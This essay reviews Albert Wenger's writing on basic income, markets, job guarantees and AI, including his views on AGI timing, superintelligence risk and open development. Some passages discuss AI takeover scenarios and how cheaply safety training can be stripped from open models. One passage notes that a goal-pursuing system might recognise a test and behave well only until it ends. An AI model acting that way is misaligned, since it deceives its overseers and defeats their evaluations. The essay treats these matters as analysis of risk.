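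Wenger's definition answers most of this. A company that can't finance a data center lacks something it wants, but people's need for food and shelter hasn't changed. The trouble is that the same answer would apply to any investment boom, unless the boom left needs unmet, for example because data centers took electricity that homes required. Wenger thought energy was already somewhat tight in many countries, though he expected existing capital to fix that quickly.

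A harder objection concerns knowledge, which Wenger includes in his list of humanity's needs. He thinks capital no longer limits the pursuit of it and cites the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as an example of what people can now build. But AI systems now prove theorems and help with research, and how much they do depends partly on how many chips are available to run them. Capital can therefore buy a substitute for human attention, so if humanity is short of attention for its most important problems, it is also short of the machines that could supply more. His definition doesn't account for this, and the objection will get stronger as AI does more research.

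### What markets leave out

Wenger argues that markets can't direct attention well because they rely on prices, and many important things have none. He gives four reasons in the 2018 draft of *World After Capital* on Continuations.

The first is that an extra copy of a digital product costs almost nothing to supply. Suppose an online course costs $60,000 to make, 10,000 people would pay $8 for it, and another 40,000 would pay $1. At $8 the maker earns $80,000, but 40,000 people go without a course that would cost almost nothing to give them. At $1 everyone buys it, but the maker takes in only $50,000 and loses $10,000. The course is worth $120,000 to its users, twice what it costs to make, yet no single price covers that cost and reaches all of them. Student discounts can help, but only where sellers can tell who would pay more.

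In *We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them* (2020), an interview with the Basic Income Pilot Project, Wenger connected wages to the cost of serving one more customer. He said that one more car buyer means more work for somebody, while one more YouTube viewer brings in advertising money without creating any work. The argument fits AI less well than video. Wenger lists medical diagnosis among the services that cost essentially nothing to provide, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity.

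His second reason is extreme uncertainty. Large asteroids hit the Earth millions of years apart, so he thinks no price can show how much to spend on deflecting them. But scientists can estimate how often impacts happen, and markets neglect the problem mainly because a company that deflected an asteroid would protect everyone, including people who hadn't paid. His third reason is new knowledge that is far from any product, such as early work on quantum computing, and his fourth is anything deeply personal, such as time with one's children.

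Climate change is a weak example of a missing price because governments can create that price by taxing carbon. Wenger often uses the example, even though he had proposed a carbon tax in 2012.

Zingales accepted that markets produce too little knowledge and misjudge rare disasters. But he thought people who neglect their families are solely to blame, because they control their own time. Wenger replied that they don't, because platforms collect attention and resell it to advertisers, and YouTube's algorithm is built to hold as much of it as possible. That is a good reply, but it is a different complaint, because here attention does have a price, which advertisers pay.

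### From one loop to the other

Wenger thinks most human attention goes into the job loop, the cycle of selling time for wages and spending them. Freelancers are in it too. A graphic designer gets out only by making something that keeps selling without further work, such as a template. He thinks the loop has become a trap because advertising and rivalry with the neighbors push people to spend more, which ties them to jobs they hate.

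Wenger wants people to move into the knowledge loop, in which they learn something, use it to create something new, and share the result so others can learn from it. Knowledge in this sense includes art and music. In *World After Capital: The Knowledge Loop*, on Continuations, he traces the loop back to the invention of writing. He wrote his book this way, posting drafts on Continuations and revising them after readers commented.

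In December 2016, Wenger told New America that "we want a future without work, not a future of work". In a Continuations post the following May, he called for a new social contract to make this possible. Industrialization had replaced the obligations between lords and commoners with a bargain between labor and capital, which he said Bismarck helped to start. He wanted the next contract to include a basic income but wrote that this was "not enough". He argued that individuals should also control computation, which a few large companies now dominate.

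In his TEDx talk, Wenger proposed a right to be represented by a bot, meaning software that acts for its user. A driver's bot could deal with Uber, Lyft and a drivers' cooperative at once and pick whichever charged the lowest commission, so none of them could charge much. On *Capitalisn't* he added that the law should make large platforms open their systems to such software, for a fee no higher than what they earn from a typical free user. Zingales thought this was the right solution but saw "zero chance" that Congress would pass it, because it threatens the platforms' business model.

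### Paying for it

Wenger discussed the cost of a basic income most fully in a speech at New York University, which he posted in July 2019 as *Universal Basic Income* on Union Square Ventures' website. Paying each adult $1,000 a month, and each child less, would cost about $3.3 trillion a year, roughly equal to all federal revenue at the time. But the World Economic Forum (2018) had also criticized estimates that just multiply the payment by the population, because many people would pay some of the money back. Wenger wanted a flat 35% tax on all income from the first dollar. A worker who earns $20,000 a year and pays no income tax today would receive $12,000 and owe $7,000, for a net cost of $5,000.

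Wenger estimated the net cost of a basic income at $1.5 trillion. Cutting other programs would save $500 billion, and taxes on carbon, financial trades or consumption could raise the rest. He also suggested covering part of the cost with newly created money, which would go equally to everyone instead of entering the economy through bank loans.

Net cost is the right measure of how much money changes hands between people, but it understates the tax increase. Reducing the cost from $3.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion takes $1.8 trillion in additional income tax, before counting the new taxes. The worker in the example would also keep only 65 cents of each extra dollar she earned. Zingales worried that such taxes would discourage work. Wenger cites trials in which people who received cash worked only slightly less, but trials don't raise anyone's taxes to fund the payments.

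Zingales also noticed that advocates propose a payment of 1,000 whether the currency is dollars, pounds or euros. Wenger's case depends on the payment covering basic needs, and in New York $1,000 wouldn't cover the rent. In the TEDx talk he answered that technology was making goods cheaper and that free online resources would do the same for education and healthcare, but he did not explain how technology would make land in a crowded city cheaper.

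### What people would do with the time

Reiner Hoffmann, then head of Germany's trade union confederation, called basic income a "severance payment", and McLean raised the dignity of work. Wenger replies that getting one's purpose from a job is a habit of the industrial age, and that a medieval peasant would have named religion or community instead. This made McLean doubt her own view. Wenger's example shows that a society can find purpose elsewhere over generations, but that does little to help a truck driver who loses his job at 55.

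Zingales asked whether people with free time would produce knowledge. Professors with tenure often do, but universities select them for it, and he suspected many other people would rather play video games. Wenger answered that only some people need to succeed, as long as many more get the chance. The nonprofit OpenResearch tested part of this by giving 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Its results, published in 2024, showed that they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who got $50 a month, and that the largest share of the freed time went to leisure. Wenger could still be right, because a few unusually talented people wouldn't show up in these averages, but grants and prizes might be a much cheaper way to find them. His own example of neglected talent is Einstein, who had to take a job in a patent office but published his theory of special relativity while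 working there.

### A guaranteed job instead

Several Democratic candidates for president in 2020 preferred a federal job guarantee, which would offer government work to anyone who wanted it. Wenger criticized the idea on Continuations on Labor Day, apparently in 2019. He feared that officials would create jobs by avoiding modern machinery, like going back to building railroads with shovels. Elder care needs many more workers, but he thought Washington would run it badly because the work is so local. He argued that a basic income would let communities organize care themselves and would support the people, mostly women, who already provide it unpaid.

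Supporters of a job guarantee have an answer to the point about Washington. The economist Pavlina Tcherneva, for example, proposes that the federal government pay the wages while local governments and nonprofits choose the work. A guarantee also costs less than a basic income, because it pays only those who sign up. And a basic income would not necessarily provide the care, since 40 hours of help a week at $15 an hour costs about $2,600 a month, more than twice the payment Wenger proposed. His objection about make-work is harder to answer, and it gets stronger as machines improve, because a government that promises everyone a job has to keep finding tasks worth giving to people.

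## What he expected of machine learning, and how his view changed

Wenger's fears about jobs depended on how fast machines would improve, and in 2012 he was working from old knowledge. He had first read about neural networks in a book from 1986. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the program's answers fit a set of examples. In a *Tech Tuesday* post on Continuations in late 2012, Wenger discussed recent progress in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton's work on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, and a Google paper about a system that had learned to recognize faces without labeled examples. He suggested that readers "build a brain", then admitted that this was a vast overstatement for simulating a few neurons.

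Around the same time, in *A Personal Learning Agenda for 2013*, on Continuations, he called his knowledge of machine learning and AI "woefully outdated". He bought a standard textbook and considered taking a class, partly because he expected good investments in the area. Google's self-driving cars impressed him most. He thought large data sets, computing power and better algorithms had together produced "a major acceleration point".

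He gave figures for this in *Machine Intelligence Progress is Accelerating*, published on Continuations in about 2015, judging by its examples. In 2004, the best vehicle in a desert race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, covered barely eight miles. By 2012, Google's cars had driven several hundred thousand miles on public roads. But those cars had a person at the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. So it took eight years to go from the desert race to supervised driving on public roads, and another eight to remove the supervisor. The second step matters more for jobs, because a car that needs a supervisor saves no wages.

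In the same post Wenger worried about work, which he thought specialized machines were enough to disrupt. He wrote that he did not "(yet) worry" about machines taking over the world as in *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

### Could general intelligence arrive suddenly?

Wenger explained this further in "Brief Q and A on Artificial General Intelligence", on Continuations. The post mentions OpenAI, so it dates from December 2015 or later. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he meant a machine able to do anything a human can do, including coming up with new explanations. He argued that a machine could put taxi drivers out of work without being an AGI, as long as it drove better and more cheaply than they do. This is right about driving, but many jobs combine several tasks. A delivery driver, for example, also carries parcels up the stairs, which a self-driving van can't do.

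He also thought people could build AGI without knowing how human intelligence works, just as tinkerers got heavier-than-air machines to fly and a researcher found the first antibiotic more or less by accident. Large language models have since made this view more plausible, because their developers got them to write and reason without first working out how people do it. He was less convincing when he added that understanding human intelligence would probably be enough to build AGI. In the 1930s physicists worked out how the sun produces its energy, but nobody built a fusion power plant in the rest of the century.

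Wenger wrote "We have no idea" about the timing. He reasoned that systems often improve slowly for a long time and then become universal with one small step. The physicist David Deutsch had made a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), also using writing and computers as examples.

Wenger's first example is the alphabet. He says people wrote for thousands of years with pictures and combinations of pictures, until letters with no meaning of their own let them write anything. The history doesn't quite support him. Letters made writing easier to learn, but Sumerian and Egyptian scribes could already write down what they could say, because many of their signs stood for sounds. Chinese writers still manage without an alphabet. The Egyptians do illustrate another part of his argument, that people can overlook a simple step for a long time. They had signs for single consonants more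 than a thousand years before anyone wrote with such signs alone.

Computation is a much better example. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can check whether a row of coins has an even number of heads, since it only has to remember "even" or "odd". It can't check whether a row of any length has as many heads as tails, because the difference can grow larger than its number of states. If the machine can also write on an unlimited tape, it can keep count. Given enough time, a suitably designed machine of this kind can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The boundary here is sharp, and mathematicians have proved where it lies.

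Nobody has proved anything comparable about intelligence, and it may have no such boundary. A computer can also be universal without being useful for a particular task. ENIAC, finished in 1945, was universal apart from its limited memory, but it was far too slow and had far too little memory to recognize a face.

Wenger's remaining example is AI itself, which had been elusive for more than 50 years and then arrived in less than ten. He thought the simple step had been mostly "faster computation and a lot more data". But both grow gradually, and anyone can measure them. If AGI depends mainly on them, people would have more warning of it than they had of the alphabet, and could make some estimate of when it would arrive. Still, Wenger claimed only that a sudden arrival was possible.

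Asked whether AGI would be bad for humans, he again wrote that he had no idea. He found some scenarios in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "quite, well, entertaining", such as one in which a machine drugs people because it was told to make them happy. But he considered the danger well worth thinking about, because AGI could come without warning. He wanted the research done in public instead of inside a large corporation, and he praised OpenAI for this reason.

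### Second opinions for neural networks

In 2017, MIT Technology Review warned that nobody really knew how the most advanced algorithms worked. Wenger replied in *No One Really Knows*, on Continuations, that nobody knows how people do what they do either, yet we let them drive cars and diagnose diseases. Nor can anyone grasp a large software system as a whole. He thought the useful question was how a system fails and how to guard against it. Just as patients get a second opinion in case a doctor is wrong, engineers can run several neural networks and act only when the networks agree.

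How much this helps depends on whether the networks make different mistakes. Suppose two networks each miss a tumor in 10% of the patients who have one. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in only 1% of those patients. If they trained on the same scans and tend to miss the same tumors, both may miss it in nearly 10%, so their agreement adds very little evidence. Related mistakes are a real problem with neural networks. By 2017 researchers knew that an image altered to fool one network often fools others too.

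Wenger was right that people use many things they don't understand, and his advice suits a network that reads scans. The advice works less well for a system that can pursue goals and recognize a test, since such a system might behave well only until the test is over. He didn't discuss that case in 2017.

### New humans

He had already written about more capable machines in *Preparing for Superintelligence*, on Continuations. It is undated but probably from around 2016, when he was drafting *World After Capital*. In the book he argues that recorded knowledge is what makes humans distinctive. A machine with general intelligence would have knowledge too, so he called such machines "new humans".

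He asked what a superintelligence would learn from human behavior, rather than repeating the arguments about whether people could contain one. He pointed to how people keep animals in factory farms (he admitted that he eats meat himself) and discriminate against each other over biological differences. Machines would have very different bodies from ours, so he thought discrimination was a terrible thing to teach them. He also worried that people might create new humans by accident, fail to recognize them and mistreat them.

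The weak point is that a machine can learn what people value without valuing it too, just as a con artist often understands kindness very well without being kind. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, one of the arguments Wenger chose not to repeat. But Wenger's question has become more practical since then, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and the models imitate much of what is in it.

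Wenger kept this idea. In 2025 or later, in *Philosophy Mondays*, on Continuations, he wrote that he still called such machines humans on purpose, because he believed the values that follow from knowledge would apply to them too. But he became less sure whether a machine would need emotions to count as human. In the early post he argued that it wouldn't, since people's own emotions vary so widely. In the book he leaves that question open and adds another about consciousness.

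### The crisis he expected

In those years Wenger's greatest fear about the future was climate change. He was still writing the book when he published "Timing of World After Capital: An Echo of Keynes", an undated post on Continuations. In it he worried that the book would share the fate of a famous 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes, which predicted that people would eventually work only 15 hours a week. Wenger wrote that Keynes had failed to foresee that the Second World War would complete the transition to the industrial age. Wenger feared that his own hopes would likewise come true only after a huge crisis, and thought climate change was the most likely cause.

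Wenger doubted that politics would adapt peacefully. He said nothing about AI being slow, though the post's title can be misread that way. He also drew only part of the lesson from Keynes's predictions. Keynes was roughly right about how much richer people would become, but long after the war, the 15-hour week he predicted still hasn't arrived, and Americans on company payrolls work about 34 hours a week. Wenger's goal of freeing people from jobs could fail in the same way, with machines producing far more and most people still working full time.

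### The change in 2023

Wenger began to write about AI with much more urgency in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In the first part of *Thinking About AI*, he said he was responding to extraordinary progress over recent years "and especially the last few months". He thought anyone still calling the new systems a parlor trick was moving the goalposts to "a far away city". The later parts apparently date from April, since they mention a viral fake picture of the pope and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, both from late March.

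He distinguished two ways AI could threaten humanity's existence. In one, people lose their grip on reality because they can no longer tell what is fake. He wrote on Continuations that he wasn't "losing any sleep over it", arguing that propagandists had long been able to make fakes and struggled mainly to distribute them, that AI assistants could flag suspicious material, and that people could practice mindfulness. His point about distribution is sound for a picture meant for millions. It is weaker for a million different messages, each written to deceive one person, because writing them was the expensive part before AI.

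The other threat, which he called "much more worrisome", was a superintelligence that removes humanity as an obstacle to its own goals. In the third part of *Thinking About AI*, on Continuations, he wrote that this was not certain and that a superintelligence might well be benevolent, but he thought any likelihood above zero was reason enough for caution. That bar is too low, because it treats very different risks alike. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance to 80 million. Only the second would justify reorganizing an industry. Wenger did not estimate the likelihood.

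He explained his new urgency by writing that people had to accept that superintelligences would come "faster than we had previously thought". He did not say that he had once considered them impossible or harmless, and his earlier posts don't suggest that he had. He had written "(yet)" in about 2015, and soon afterwards called AGI a problem worth thinking about.

Even so, he rejected both the six-month pause and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down development worldwide, by force if necessary. His reasons were that countries had failed to coordinate against more obvious dangers and that he didn't want governments to control who could buy chips. Instead he wanted governments or very rich people to fund a benign superintelligence. Developers usually train a model on text from the web first and correct its behavior afterwards, which Wenger compared to raising a child without moral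 guidance and then occasionally telling the adult off. He proposed training the model on a large collection of moral reasoning before training it on other text.

The comparison with a child may mislead, because a neural network can lose what it learned early when it trains on something else. A vast amount of web text could erase the moral lessons that came before it, so developers would probably have to keep mixing those lessons in. But Wenger had good reason to distrust corrections added at the end because, as he soon pointed out, other people can remove them.

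He also wanted to make civilization harder to destroy, for example by having many more places that can make chips. This would help after a war or an asteroid strike. Having more of them would also make it harder to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, a drawback he didn't mention.

### How to warn people

By about June 2023 Wenger was worrying about how warnings of existential risk from AI would be received and used. In *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*, on Continuations, he wrote that if nothing terrible happened soon, people would dismiss the danger for years, as they had with climate change. He also wrote that some experts saw talk of extinction as a distraction from bias and inequality, and that companies such as OpenAI might be using the danger to obtain rules that kept competitors out.

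He advised people to stay measured, acknowledge the other risks and watch for anticompetitive motives. But he was also glad that Yudkowsky took an uncompromising position, because it made milder concern seem reasonable. These two aims are hard to combine, because the public may not distinguish between the people giving warnings. If the most alarming ones lose credibility, the measured ones could too.

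Wenger came closest to explaining a change of mind in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, posted on Continuations in November 2023. He had long favored permissionless innovation, the principle that people shouldn't need approval to build new technology. In the post, he wrote that "people like myself" would do well to acknowledge that this principle had a real problem. He cited research showing that language models could give more people access to pandemic viruses, and that removing a model's safety training was cheap once its developer had published it for anyone to download.

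He also criticized Marc Andreessen, with whom he had argued about jobs in 2014 and whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* had just come out. Wenger objected that Andreessen dismissed people with safety concerns as Luddites, which did not make the risks go away. But he also opposed heavy regulation, because he thought governments could enforce it only by controlling which chips people buy and which programs they publish.

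His alternative was a world with very little privacy, where others would notice someone building a biological weapon in a basement. He compared it to the small community he grew up in, where neighbors checked on anyone who hadn't left the house all day. But neighbors who discover a weapons laboratory still need someone with the power to shut it down, so he can't do without the state as easily as he suggests. In the short run, he proposed that companies disclose what they train their models on and how much the training costs. He also suggested a temporary, voluntary moratorium on much larger open models, which he thought could work because few organizations could afford to train them.

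### Zero, one or many

Less than a year later, Wenger called for open superintelligence in *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever*, a post on Continuations apparently from September 2024. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China did. Wenger said recent meetings had led him to think the national security establishment might agree with Aschenbrenner. He did not say what had happened to the moratorium.

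"The safest number of ASIs is 0. The least safe number is 1", Wenger wrote, using the abbreviation for artificial superintelligence. He had resigned himself to ASI being built, because companies and countries saw too much to gain from it. He reasoned that if there were only one ASI and it launched a swarm of deadly drones, nobody could trust it to stop them. Other ASIs might stop the drones, and they wouldn't have to care about people to do so.

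He supported this with a calculation. If each of the other ASIs has a 10% chance of stopping the attack, the probability that all *n* of them fail is 0.9 to the power *n*. With 22 other ASIs, that is just below 10%, so there is a better than 90% chance that at least one succeeds.

The arithmetic is correct, but it starts after the attack has begun, and every additional ASI is also another possible attacker. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of attempting a catastrophe, and each of the others has Wenger's 10% chance of stopping it:

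| Number of ASIs | Chance that at least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 23 | 11% |
| 50 | 1% |

On these invented numbers, 35 or more ASIs are safer than one, but 2 to 34 are more dangerous. Wenger could object that an ASI with rivals commands fewer resources and so is less likely to attack. He would also say that a lone ASI gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Both are good points, but the argument for having many ASIs has to depend on them because the calculation can't establish it.

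The calculation also has the same weakness as his second opinions from 2017, because it treats the failures as unrelated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the ASIs share a flaw that stops any of them from helping, and otherwise each has a 20% chance of success. Each ASI still has a 10% chance of helping overall, but the chance that 22 of them stop the attack is now just under half, and adding more could never raise it above half. Open development may make this worse, since people who copy and modify the same published model also copy its flaws.

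Wenger had wanted AGI research to be public since at least the Q&A. By 2023 he no longer trusted OpenAI to do that research publicly, and the "Actually Open" in his title is plainly a dig at the company's name.

### Since 2025

In a recent post on Continuations, Wenger wrote that technology was advancing while moral progress had stalled, and that he was also funding research on building values into AI through the Eutopia Foundation. This continues his 2023 interest in teaching machines morality. His view that humanity lacks attention hasn't changed either. The announcement of an October 2025 talk, mitte.ch's *What can AI do (and what can't it do)?*, describes it as the scarce resource.

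The second edition of his book, The World After Capital, grew out of a suggestion by his friend Dominik Wichmann, whom he thanks in the *Acknowledgments*. In the online *Preface*, he still presents the climate crisis as the urgent example of a problem people neglect, and he doesn't mention AI.

Wenger returned to economics in "Modeling The AGI Economy", which the website of his firm, USV, lists among his newest posts. He and Anthropic's AI model Claude built a simulation of an economy with advanced AI. In their simulation, without redistribution, the poorest tenth can buy less when two companies dominate, even as total output soars. If many companies compete instead, goods get cheaper but wealth still concentrates. Wenger concludes on Continuations that a good outcome requires both competition and redistribution, as he had already believed. He warned that the program might contain errors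 and called it a way to build intuition, not a forecast.

His expectations about the pace of progress have proved partly right. Self-driving cars took longer to arrive than the acceleration he saw in 2012 suggested, while AI has advanced very fast in language and mathematics. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which comes close to the new explanations he required of AGI. But the systems still fail at some ordinary office work. So far general ability has developed unevenly over several years, rather than arriving in the single small step he thought possible.

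Aschenbrenner is much more specific about timing than Wenger, who gives no year in any of these posts. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that Aschenbrenner kept to his 2028 prediction even after his fund lost 65% in one quarter. In Wenger's simulation, automation rises along a smooth curve over 40 periods, so the economy never has to cope with general intelligence arriving all at once.
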